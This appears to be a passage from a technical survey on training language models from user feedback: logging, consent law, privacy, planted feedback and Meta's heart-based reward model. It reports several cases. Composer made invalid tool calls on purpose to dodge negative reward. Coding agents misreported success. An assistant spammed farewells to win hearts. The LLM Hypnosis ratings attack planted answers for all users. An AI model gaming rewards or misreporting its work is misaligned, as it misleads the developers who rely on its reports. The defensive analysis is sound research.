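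Selecting for positive feedback appeared to help slightly, even with data this noisy. After the open model Mistral-7B was fine-tuned on about 8,400 of the positive examples, GPT-4 preferred its answers to the original model's 78% of the time. Fine-tuning on random chats instead achieved 75%. The original was a raw pretrained model, so most of the gain came from learning the format of a chat or imitating better models. The selection itself added 3 to 6 points, depending on which model judged the answers.

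In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first and found much more feedback. Their data included 34 random conversations from WildChat, a collection of logs that users of a free chatbot service agreed to share. The user's second message contained feedback in 30 of them. The sample is small, and WildChat users tend to bring longer, more complex tasks than LMSYS users, who often come to test models. Finding the feedback automatically was hard here too. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini caught only 36% of it, and 61% of what it flagged was correct.

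Liu and colleagues also found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. In LMSYS, many came from people who were trying to get models to break their safety rules and praised them when they did. Training on all praised answers would teach a model to comply with such requests.

They therefore focused on complaints and tested whether the content of a complaint helps in training. They took 20,000 conversations in which a user had complained and had GPT-4o-mini write a better answer to each, either from the original request alone or from the request and the complaint. They then trained smaller models to imitate the new answers. For one of these models, Vicuna-7B, including the complaints from WildChat raised the score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, from 6.38 to 6.86. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex questions, including them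 lowered the score from 28.0 to 23.4, below the 26.0 that Vicuna-7B scored before this training.

One suggested explanation is that WildBench requests are already precise, and a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows such requests less closely. *UPSHIFT* (2026) makes the related point that a follow-up may move the task forward instead of correcting the answer, and that the user's goals may change along the way.

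Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. This feedback is useful for revising the recipe, but a model trained on it might give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. They used a language model to sort real feedback, and it classified only 47.9% of cases as feedback that should apply to everyone asking the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its classifications. A developer can use the remaining feedback for personalisation, but should keep it out of general training.

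Their main argument is that earlier tests underrated feedback because the judges missed the improvement. They had two models revise 1,000 real answers with and without the user's feedback. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases with feedback and 70% without. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed it in 53% with feedback and 26% without. In cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem, a stronger model compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback. It preferred the correct one only 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen.

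The result for real conversations is less certain than it looks because human annotators often disagreed with the automatic test of whether a problem was fixed. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.24 for these conversations and 0.81 for a separate set of answers into which the researchers had planted known errors. Feedback also helped on that second set, raising Gemini's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6%. Poor judging also doesn't easily explain Liu and colleagues' results, since GPT-4 scored both of their benchmarks and the scores moved in opposite directions.

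In a smaller test, Qwen3-8B fixed more of the planted errors when it got more detailed feedback. It fixed 49% unaided, 60% when told only that something was wrong (which is all a thumbs-down conveys), 66% when told what the problem was, and 81% when told how to fix it.

Training on follow-ups worked better in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, which had models learn directly from users' replies in 14,000 WildChat conversations. Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares its answers with a reference model's, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on an instruction-following test. Qwen3-4B gained 8 points on AlpacaEval but lost about 1 point on difficult maths and coding questions. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also reports gains from training on real conversations. Both papers used fixed collections of old chats, so neither tested a full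 deployment loop.

How the developer defines feedback makes a big difference to how much of it is positive. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, had a language model judge from users' next messages whether they seemed satisfied. By July 2025, good interactions were more than four times as common as bad ones, whereas Don-Yehiya and colleagues had extracted about fifteen negative examples for every positive one. The studies covered different users and models, but they also measured different things, since someone can seem satisfied without praising anything. People find such judgements hard too. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on the research, human annotators who rated the quality of 149 conversations agreed only slightly with each other (kappa = 0.13).

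Chatterji and colleagues also found large differences between topics. Self-expression, which includes small talk and role play, had more than seven good interactions for every bad one, while multimedia, which includes making images, had only 1.7. Developers should compare responses to similar requests. Otherwise, the reward may favour topics that put people in a good mood, even if those topics are no more valuable to users.

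### What to record

Developers can check for most of these problems only if they saved the right data during the interaction. Each interaction's record should contain seven things, whether or not the user gave feedback.

| Field | Why the developer needs it |
|---|---|
| Model version, including instructions and settings | To compare versions and tell which data is still on-policy |
| Full context | To know what the user was asking for and what the model could see |
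| Response, including actions and failed attempts | To know exactly what earned the outcome |
| Probability with which the model sampled the response | To estimate how a different version would have done |
| Time | To give every response the same period in which to succeed or fail |
| Later events, each with its own time | To connect the response to edits, replies and outcomes |
| Consent status | To leave out data that the developer may not use |

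A message can be meaningless without its context. Chatterji and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for cultural activities to do with teenagers and later writes only "10 more". Their quality classifier reads the ten messages before the one in question and the two after it.

The record of responses has to include failures. When Composer needs to read a file or run a command, it makes a tool call, a structured request to other software. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then received no negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as negative.

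Developers can use the sampling probability to reweight outcomes, as Microsoft's Decision Service did with clicks on news articles. If the old version gave a response with probability 0.02 and the new one would give it with probability 0.03, the outcome should count 1.5 times towards the estimate for the new version. A language model writes one token at a time, so the ratio for a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the new version makes each of 200 tokens 2% more likely, the response counts $1.02^{200} \approx 52$ times, and a few such responses can dominate the estimate. Training methods can limit the weight of each token, but only if the log contains its probability. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* had to use a biased approximation because the WildChat logs lack these probabilities.

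The record should also include later events from outside the conversation. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions for moments when a developer corrected or objected to an agent. They found 16,118, but the chat showed a resolution in only 9.33% of them. Chat logs also don't show when a developer silently rejects the code or fixes it by hand. The agent's report is a poor substitute for this outside evidence, since 22.6% of the problems involved an agent misreporting its work, for example by claiming success too early.

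Consent can change after the interaction. Chatterji and colleagues excluded deleted conversations and people who had opted out of training. A developer building a training set needs the current consent status, so the record should link to that status instead of storing only the choice the user made at the time.

### Delay and long tasks

Slow feedback makes recent answers look better than they are. Suppose 30% of the refund shop's customers reopen their cases, spread evenly over the week after each answer. If the shop releases a new version that is no better and checks its first answers two days later, fewer than 9% of the customers who received them will have reopened their cases. A fixed waiting period, like the Decision Service's, avoids this error.

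Long agent tasks add a second difficulty. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on Composer to become less frequent but clearer as its tasks get longer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. But that result may depend on fifty actions, and the developer has to work out which of them made it better or worse, a problem called *credit assignment*.

Even a direct complaint may concern something much earlier in the session. An objection in the eighth turn may make sense only in light of an instruction in the third, so Tang and colleagues had a language model read each session as a whole. In a first pass, the model often invented problems, for example by objecting to things the developer hadn't minded. A second pass checked each claimed problem against quotations from the session and discarded almost half. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of the remaining problems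 to be real.

The simplest approach to credit assignment is to give every action the reward of the whole task. If one mistaken deletion ruins a task of fifty actions, the other forty-nine get the same low reward. Useful actions also appear in successful tasks, so the errors tend to cancel out over many sessions, but this takes a lot of data. If a certain kind of action lowers the success rate from 70% to 60%, the developer needs about 360 sessions with it and 360 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The comparison can also mislead, because agents don't choose actions at random. If an agent runs more tests on difficult projects, which fail more often, testing will look harmful.

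More detailed records help to narrow down the cause. The tool that Baumann and colleagues used links each session to the project's saved changes and records who wrote each line, so a developer can trace a deleted line back to the agent. Within a single response, *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* assigns credit to each token by comparing its probability before and after the model sees the user's reply:

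$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $o$ is the user's reply, $y_i$ is the token and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the response before it. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet", and complains. Given the complaint, the model assigns the extra words a lower probability, so training discourages them. If the probability of one of those words falls from 0.5 to 0.05, its score is $\log 0.1 \approx -2.3$. The method depends on the model interpreting the complaint correctly, and it scores a single response, not a task of fifty actions.

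Developers also have to decide how to score an action that leaves nothing to judge. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. At one point it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Jackson and colleagues write that its editing rate would have fallen steeply if they had not noticed the change and adjusted the reward.

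## Getting permission to use the data and keeping out planted feedback

A developer that has logged a session still needs permission to train on it. The refund shop's records contain names, addresses and purchases, and a coding tool's records may contain parts of an unreleased product. The developer has to decide which legal basis to rely on, how to tell users about the training, whether to have them opt in or let them opt out, how long to keep the records, whether to include business customers' data, and what to do when someone asks it to delete their data.

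### What users currently agree to

Under their terms in late 2026, four large providers let individuals refuse to have their data used for training, and by default none of them trained on business customers' data.

| Provider | Individual accounts | Effect of refusing | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The user has to choose | No future training on old or new chats | Outside the consumer terms |
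| OpenAI | Training on by default | No training on new conversations | Excluded unless the organisation opts in |
| GitHub Copilot | Training on by default | GitHub stops collecting from then on | Excluded unless the customer authorises it |
| Cursor | Training allowed if Privacy Mode is off | No training while Privacy Mode is on | Privacy Mode on by default for teams |

Anthropic's terms changed the most. Under its *Privacy Policy* (2024), Anthropic trained on chats only if its systems flagged them for safety review or users reported or volunteered them. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced that Free, Pro and Max users would have to choose whether to allow training. To keep using Claude, existing users had to choose by 8 October 2025. Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years if users agree and for 30 days if they refuse. Anthropic describes this as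 giving users a choice, but Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, classed it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic may now use chats unless the user disables the setting. This matters because many people leave default settings unchanged. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, users kept this control when the policy changed again in July 2026.

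GitHub began training on individual users' Copilot data on 24 April 2026. The data include suggestions the programmer accepted or modified, code around the cursor, file names and ratings. GitHub does not train on private repositories "at rest", meaning the stored projects. But programmers could easily miss that GitHub may train on the code Copilot reads while they work on a private project.

Opting out of training doesn't always cover all of a user's data. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* says that if a user who has opted out clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. OpenAI may also use sessions in a programme for sensitive security work, whatever the user's general setting, and its coding tool Codex has a separate switch for data from the user's coding environment. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar rule for ratings,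 under which the company stores the entire rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it. A person who clicks thumbs-down to complain about one sentence may not realise that the company can use the whole conversation.

A Google email from the summer of 2026 shows how notice can go wrong. It told users that the company would train AI on their search history and on data from services such as Maps and Translate. Smalley (2026) reports in *Google to stop blocking search history* that the subject line didn't mention AI, that many people missed the email, and that users who refused had to give up their search history. After much criticism, Google announced on 30 November that it would separate the setting for AI training from the one for search history.

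Business customers get different treatment because they have confidential material and the bargaining power to protect it, and they often owe duties to their own customers. If the refund shop runs its assistant on another company's model, European law usually makes the shop responsible for deciding how to use its customers' data, while the model's supplier handles the data on the shop's instructions. So the supplier can't simply add those chats to its own training set.

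### What European law asks

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Developers mostly choose between consent and *legitimate interest*. Consent requires a clear positive act, so leaving a switch on doesn't count. Legitimate interest allows a company to use data without asking first, provided that it needs the data for a lawful purpose and that people's interests and rights don't outweigh that purpose. An opt-out system therefore has to rely on legitimate interest, which is the basis GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) names for users in the European Economic Area and the UK.

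The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, explained how this applies to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. The developer has to identify a real and specific interest, show that no less intrusive method would reasonably achieve its aim, and weigh the interest against the effect on the people whose data it uses. The refund shop could probably meet the first requirement, since giving correct refund answers is a specific aim. It would fail the second if it kept customers' names and card numbers, because the model doesn't need them to learn the deadline for returns. The third depends partly on what customers reasonably expect. Someone asking about a late refund may not expect their conversation to be used to train a model, and in the Board's view, publishing the required information isn't enough to create that expectation.

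The Board also listed measures that can help a developer pass the third test, including replacing identifiers, offering an unconditional opt-out, and giving people a reasonable time to object between collecting the data and training on it. A developer that releases a new model every few months can easily wait, but with Composer's five-hour cycle, users need the chance to object before the session begins.

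The GDPR gives special protection to information about health, religion, politics and sexuality. A developer needs a further ground besides legitimate interest, such as explicit consent, to use it. This is awkward for chat assistants because people bring up their illnesses without being asked.

Later guidance has mostly added detail. In 2025 the French regulator, CNIL, published recommendations on using legitimate interest as a legal basis for developing AI. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state that AI development can be a legitimate interest and to give people an unconditional right to object to this use of their data.

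### Whether deletion can reach a trained model

Deleting a chat from storage doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* explains that if a user deletes a chat or withdraws permission, Anthropic leaves the data out of future training, but the data stay in training runs already in progress and in finished models.

According to the European Data Protection Board, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of obtaining someone's data from it, by analysing the weights or by asking it questions, is insignificant. Otherwise the GDPR still applies to the model. If the developer trained it unlawfully, a regulator can order the developer to erase the data set or even the model. The US Federal Trade Commission used a similar remedy in 2021, when it required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete face recognition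 models built with users' photos.

The only sure way to remove a record's influence is to train again without it. How hard this is depends on how the developer runs the loop. Suppose a customer's chat enters training in the third turn of the loop and the customer deletes it a week later. If each turn starts from the previous checkpoint, every later version inherits the chat's influence. The next release will be free of it if the developer instead starts each turn from the same base model and trains on all the records it still has permission to use. Restarting from the base model takes more computing power and suits slow loops better than fast ones. Researchers have also developed quicker "unlearning" methods that adjust the finished weights, but it is difficult to prove that these remove a record's influence completely.

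### Who is missing from the data

The users who remain after all these exclusions are not typical. Cursor turns Privacy Mode on by default for teams, and its *Privacy and data* explains that administrators can prevent members from turning it off. The training data will therefore contain relatively few large company projects, with their old code and house rules, and a larger share of projects by individuals.

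Suppose that 70% of a coding tool's requests come from businesses whose data the developer can't use, and that both groups start with a success rate of 60%. Training on individuals' data raises their rate to 66% but lowers the businesses' rate to 57%, perhaps because the model has learned to rewrite code freely. The logs show a gain of 6 points. The real change is

$$0.3 \times 6 - 0.7 \times 3 = -0.3 \text{ points}$$

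If a group is underrepresented in the training data, the developer can give its records more weight. For example, if a programming language accounts for 30% of requests but only 10% of the training data, each of its records can count three times. This doesn't help a group with no records.

Ratings also distort the data. If a provider trains on rated conversations from people who have otherwise opted out, it gets only the conversations that pleased or annoyed those people enough to rate them.

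Developers can fill part of the gap with volunteers. OpenAI lets organisations choose, for each project, whether to share feedback or their inputs and outputs. GitHub trained on the interactions of Microsoft employees before it used those of customers, and reports that acceptance rates rose in several programming languages. Microsoft employees work on large professional projects, but these may not resemble a bank's. Even a few business customers who agree to test new versions would help, because they could reveal a loss like the one in the example before general release.

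### Technical protections and what they miss

A record can be unsafe to keep or train on even when the developer has permission to use it, so most developers first remove sensitive details such as names, email addresses and passwords. Automatic tools do this well, but even a small error rate leaves many of these details in a large data set. For example, a filter that catches 99.9% of a million passwords misses a thousand.

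An attack on Cursor in autumn 2026 showed how much damage a few exposed credentials can do. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* reports that an attacker obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to its supplier Fireworks, and copied records of coding sessions that Cursor was allowed to use for training. The records came from fewer than 0.05% of the users who had Privacy Mode off, and less than 0.01% of customers had credentials exposed. But the attacker used credentials from those records to get into some of Cursor's internal tools, and from there reached archived source code and customer support emails. The attacker then used another stolen credential to plant a malicious copy of an Anthropic extension in Cursor's marketplace. Up to 5,000 users may have received it before Cursor removed it about 11 hours later.

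Most of the copied sessions dated from 2025. Records become less useful for training as they age, but leaking them would still do about as much harm. A developer therefore loses little by deleting raw sessions after a few months, especially if it keeps the tests it built from them.

Removing the account name from a record also only partly protects the user's privacy. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID before using it, which stops staff from simply looking up who wrote it, but the text itself can still identify the writer. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million search queries with numbers in place of names, and *New York Times* reporters identified one user from her searches.

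Filtering out whole conversations on sensitive subjects is safer, but then the model learns nothing from users about those subjects. Keeping only totals and averages, called aggregation, is safer still and works well for comparing versions, but it doesn't retain enough detail for training on the wording of answers. Totals can also reveal information about individuals. If one report shows that 41 customers complained, and a second shows 40 after one named customer was removed from the data, anyone who sees both knows that this customer complained.

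A model can leak its training data too. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages that it had memorised word for word, some containing people's contact details. The confirmed passages came from the web, not from users' chats, but a model trained to imitate users' chats could memorise those in the same way. The risk is probably lower when the model trains on its own answers and uses only a score from the user, because it isn't trained to reproduce the user's words.

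*Differential privacy* limits this risk mathematically. Let $D$ be the training data, $D'$ the same data without one user's records, and $M$ the training process, which includes some randomness. Then for any set $S$ of possible resulting models, the process must satisfy

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

and the same must hold with $D$ and $D'$ swapped. Here $\delta$ is a very small allowance for failure, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection. With $\varepsilon = 1$, including one person's records can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely, ignoring $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 8$ the factor is almost 3,000, which promises very little on paper, though actual attacks may do much worse than the formula allows. Developers usually achieve this by capping how far each user's records can move the weights in a training step, and then adding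 random noise.

The noise added for differential privacy makes rare patterns harder to learn, and rare requests are where more data still helped the search engine Cliqz. The developer must also apply the privacy guarantee to all of a user's records together, rather than to each record. If each record has $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a user with 50 records has a combined $\varepsilon$ of 5, so their data could change the probability of a given result by a factor of up to about 148. Differential privacy also can't hide a company secret that 200 employees have each pasted into a chat, or protect the original logs from theft.

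### Users who plant feedback

Limiting each person's influence also helps against users who lie in their feedback. A competitor might want the refund shop's assistant to give wrong answers, or a criminal might want a coding tool to suggest insecure code. Ratings seem poorly suited to this, since a user can only approve or reject answers the model has already given.

*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) showed that ratings can change a model for everyone. The attacker needs no access to the training process. They use instructions in their own conversations to make the model sometimes give the answer they want, then rate the responses to favor that answer. When the developer trains on those ratings, the model becomes more likely to give the planted answer to people who never saw the instructions. A few hundred examples had a measurable effect, and the effect persisted when the training data also contained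 honest feedback.

The result is most worrying for developers who train on nearly all the ratings they receive, such as those with small products, because an attacker needs to submit little more than 300 ratings to get 300 into training. If a large provider samples 1% of its ratings at random, the attacker needs to submit about 30,000, which is easier to notice.

The simplest defence is to limit how many ratings count from any one account. Suppose 50 honest users have each rated one answer about a little-known product, and an attacker has submitted 400 ratings from one account. The attacker controls 89% of the feedback on that product. If at most three ratings per account count, the attacker's share falls to $3/53$, or about 6%. But an attacker with 100 accounts would get back to $300/350$, or 86%. The limit works only if accounts are hard to obtain, so the refund shop should count feedback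 only from people with a real order. It should also set the limit for each topic, because an attacker who supplies little of the overall feedback can still supply most of the feedback on a subject that few others discuss.

Anomaly checks flag patterns that honest users rarely produce, such as many new accounts rating similar answers on the same day. They are more reliable when they use an account's whole history. *Learning from Data in the Mixed Adversarial Non-Adversarial Case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of keeping trolls' messages out of a chatbot's training data and found that judging users by their whole record generally worked better than judging each message separately. When a product breaks, though, thousands of honest users may complain about the same thing within an hour, and a filter that discards their complaints hides the problem. Staff should therefore review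 a large cluster of similar complaints before deleting it.

To guard against the weakness that *LLM Hypnosis* exposed, the developer can remove any special instructions from the conversation and ask the model the underlying question again. If the highly rated answer appears only when the user has asked for it, the rating shouldn't affect how the model answers other people. This check will also discard some honest feedback, such as ratings from users who asked for an unusual format and liked the result.

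These defences can conflict with privacy. A developer that has cut every link between feedback and accounts can't limit an account's weight or examine its history, and can't find a user's records when the user asks to delete them. It can apply the limits before cutting the link, or replace each account name with a random code and store the key separately. European law still treats the coded records as personal data, so a developer that uses codes still has legal duties over them.

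Some planted feedback will get through, so the developer also needs *held-out tests*, which use questions and answers that never enter training. Staff or other trusted people should write them, because an attacker could corrupt tests drawn from user feedback. General tests will often miss a narrow attack. If the planted answer affects one question in 100,000, a random test of 1,000 questions has only about a 1% chance of including an affected question. The developer can improve the odds by adding questions on subjects where feedback has recently shifted and subjects where a false answer would do the most harm, such as payments and security. If a group of accounts looks suspicious, engineers can train one checkpoint with the group's feedback and another without it, then compare the checkpoints' answers on the subjects the group rated.

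## Training a reward model on user reactions

Once a developer has permission to use its records and has filtered out planted feedback, it can train a reward model on users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how Meta trained a reward model on Love reactions, the heart emoji that people can attach to a message from the Meta AI assistant, and then used that model to retrain the assistant. Users gave more hearts, but the assistant also began saying goodbye to people who weren't leaving.

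### From hearts to a score

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to interpret and linked to long-term satisfaction. To check the link to satisfaction, they tested whether people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active 8 to 14 days later, allowing for how much they had used the assistant. People who gave hearts to a 10-percentage-point larger share of messages had 8% higher odds of returning. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

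This link is weak. Odds that are 8% higher raise a 40% chance of returning to only 41.9%. Ten percentage points is also a very large change for a reaction that only 0.1% of messages receive. Even if hearts caused people to return, raising the overall rate to 0.128%, the most that Meta achieved, would increase the odds of returning by about 0.02%. More likely, people who enjoy the assistant both give hearts and come back.

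The training set had one million responses, each labelled 1 if the user gave it a heart and 0 if not. Each example also included the user's latest message and up to ten turns of earlier conversation. A random million messages would contain only about 1,000 hearts, so Han and colleagues raised their share to 10%, or 100,000. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) explains why this helps. When an event is rare, a case where it happened is more informative than a case where it didn't, and there is usually little point in collecting more than two to five times as many cases without the event as with it.

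Han and colleagues then took Llama3-8B, a small open model from Meta, and replaced the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single probability $p$ of a heart. They trained this classifier to minimise the cross-entropy loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\left[\,s \log p + (1-s)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

where $s$ is the label. If the classifier predicts 10%, the loss is 2.30 when the user gave a heart and 0.11 when the user didn't. Over many examples, the loss is lowest when $p$ matches how often similar responses received hearts.

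Most users who like a response don't react to it, so a label of 0 doesn't mean the user disliked the response. Correct refusals rarely get hearts, so the classifier gave them low scores. Han and colleagues tried filtering out the examples that caused this, but it made little difference, so they kept the examples and relied on a separate safety reward.

They tested the classifier on 5,000 conversations that took place after those in the training set. Given one random response with a heart and one without, it scored the one with a heart higher 85% of the time (an AUROC of 0.85). But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so they considered it useful mainly for tone and style.

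Han and colleagues also tested whether the reward model could predict how users would respond to a new version of the assistant. Ten versions answered the same 10,000 prompts, and their average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions that Meta had measured in A/B tests. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be from 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 would be useful. They suggest using the score to block bad releases, alongside checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety.

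However, Meta hadn't directly trained any of those ten versions to earn hearts. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows why this matters with a small example. A model gives a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. The reward ranks the good answer above the mediocre one, so it seems to track quality, but it ranks the rare bad answer highest. Training multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is its reward and a smaller $\lambda$ means stronger optimisation, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the bad answer's reward is 0.1 above the good one's, the mediocre one's is far below both, and $\lambda$ is 0.02. The bad answer then goes from 2% of responses to about 86%.

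### Correcting for the added hearts

The classifier's probabilities of a heart are too high because hearts were much more common in the training set than in real use. Collecting 100,000 hearts at the real rate would take about 100 million messages, of which 99.9 million would have no heart. The training set contained only 900,000 messages without a heart, about 1/111 as many, so the classifier's odds of a heart are about 111 times too high.

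King and Zeng give the general correction. If $\tau$ is the real share of positive cases and $\bar{y}$ is their share in the training set, then

$$\frac{p_{\text{real}}}{1-p_{\text{real}}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\tau}{1-\tau} \times \frac{1-\bar{y}}{\bar{y}}$$

With $\tau = 0.001$ and $\bar{y} = 0.1$, the last two factors multiply to 1/111.

| Classifier's prediction | Odds | Odds divided by 111 | Real chance of a heart |
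|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.009 | 0.9% |
| 90% | 9 | 0.081 | 7.5% |

The correction matters when the developer needs an actual rate, for example to forecast how many hearts a new version will receive. It doesn't change the AUROC or which of several responses scores highest, because dividing all the odds by the same number preserves their order.

A developer comparing two model versions should correct each score before averaging, because uncorrected averages can rank the versions in the wrong order. Suppose every response from one version scores 30%, while half of the other version's responses score 50% and half score 5%. The first has the higher average, 30% against 27.5%. The corrected scores, though, predict hearts on 0.38% of messages for the first and 0.47% for the second. Han and colleagues report an average of 2.2% for their baseline model, about 22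 times the real rate of hearts, which suggests that they averaged uncorrected scores. The correlation of 0.95 suggests that this did little harm.

Testing how well a classifier ranks cases won't reveal that its probabilities are wrong. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) trained classifiers on five data sets after discarding cases from the larger class until the two classes were equal in size. The average gap between predicted and actual rates rose from about 5 to 19 percentage points, while the AUROC, which measures ranking, barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. The formula can repair only the error that comes from changing the mix, not other errors in the classifier (*Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, 2024), so the developer should check the corrected predictions against a sample of ordinary traffic.

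### Three rewards and a live test

Han and colleagues combined the Love classifier with two other reward models. One predicted which of two answers annotators would find more helpful, and the other penalised unsafe answers. The helpfulness reward had a weight of 0.7 and the safety reward 0.3. The Love reward had a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in a "moderate" version and 0.3 in an "aggressive" one.

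Each reward had its own set of prompts, and those for the Love reward came from real users. The assistant, based on the larger Llama3-70B, wrote four responses to each prompt, and training moved it toward the response with the highest reward. A penalty limited how far the assistant's probabilities could move from those of the original model. Meta then ran an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version.

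| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the Love reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Love reactions increased by roughly 1% to 19% for the moderate version and 19% to 37% for the aggressive one (95% confidence intervals). Han and colleagues put the loss of helpfulness at 4% and 16%, respectively. Responses became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Love reactions rose most in role play, relationship support and casual chat.

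The classifier's average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one. Both figures are within the confidence intervals for the real increases in hearts, so the classifier still predicted hearts fairly well after Meta had trained the assistant to score highly on it. The larger problem was that a heart is a poor measure of whether an answer helped.

### Why the assistant said goodbye

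People often give a heart as they end a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The farewell probably didn't cause the heart, since conversations that go well tend to end with both. Most farewells in the data presumably followed a user's thanks or goodbye, so the classifier had few examples of how people react to a farewell that comes too early.

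The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, mostly when a user's message was unclear. In one case it kept wishing a user a good day while they typed gibberish. Both Love-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Asking fewer questions would be a serious fault in a refund assistant, which often has to ask for an order number before it can help.

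Most of the gain in hearts probably came from the warmer tone rather than the farewells. Per million messages, the aggressive version earned about 280 more hearts than the baseline and sent about 20,800 more messages containing "bye". If those messages were twice as likely as average to earn a heart, they would account for only about 21 of the extra 280. This count misses farewells that don't use the word "bye", but Meta could probably have suppressed the farewells and kept most of the hearts.

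*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers at the chatbot company Chai Research trained a reward model on labels collected automatically from user interactions and used it to reject low-scoring replies. They measured success by the length of conversations, which rose by up to 70%. Selecting for long conversations doesn't encourage a chatbot to end them early, but it may encourage the chatbot to keep people talking after they have what they came for.

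Thumbs-up ratings are biased in a similar way to hearts. Nie and colleagues found that users of Meta's social chat models often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer or a flattering goodbye but not to a clarifying question. Partly for this reason, they did not use such signals directly as rewards in reinforcement learning.

Han and colleagues suggest a remedy, which they didn't test, of optimising for hearts only among responses that score well on helpfulness. Suppose a cheerful answer scores 1.5 for helpfulness and 0.5 for Love, while a farewell scores 0.3 and 2.0. If the developer adds the scores, the farewell wins by 2.3 to 2.0. If the developer first rejects everything below 1.0 for helpfulness, the cheerful answer wins, however high the farewell scores for Love. Han and colleagues expect the helpfulness model to accept a farewell when the user is really leaving.

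The constraint should work well against farewells, which annotators can easily recognise as unhelpful. It would be less effective against flattery, because annotators may like it too. The assistant could also learn to exploit errors in the helpfulness model, especially near the threshold.

### What comparisons can and can't identify

The helpfulness model learned from pairs of answers to the same prompt, using the *Bradley–Terry model*. This gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and assumes that the probability of someone preferring $y$ to $y'$ depends only on the difference:

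$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If one answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, people should prefer the first about 73% of the time. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $y^+$ is the answer the annotator preferred and $y^-$ is the one they rejected.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that adding a constant to every score leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, which makes the 16% figure for the fall in helpfulness at Meta arbitrary too. If every score were 10 points higher, the same fall would be about 2%. The difference of 0.25 between the baseline and aggressive versions is more meaningful. When two answers differ by that much, people should prefer the higher-scoring one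 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the difference of 0.07 corresponds to 52%.

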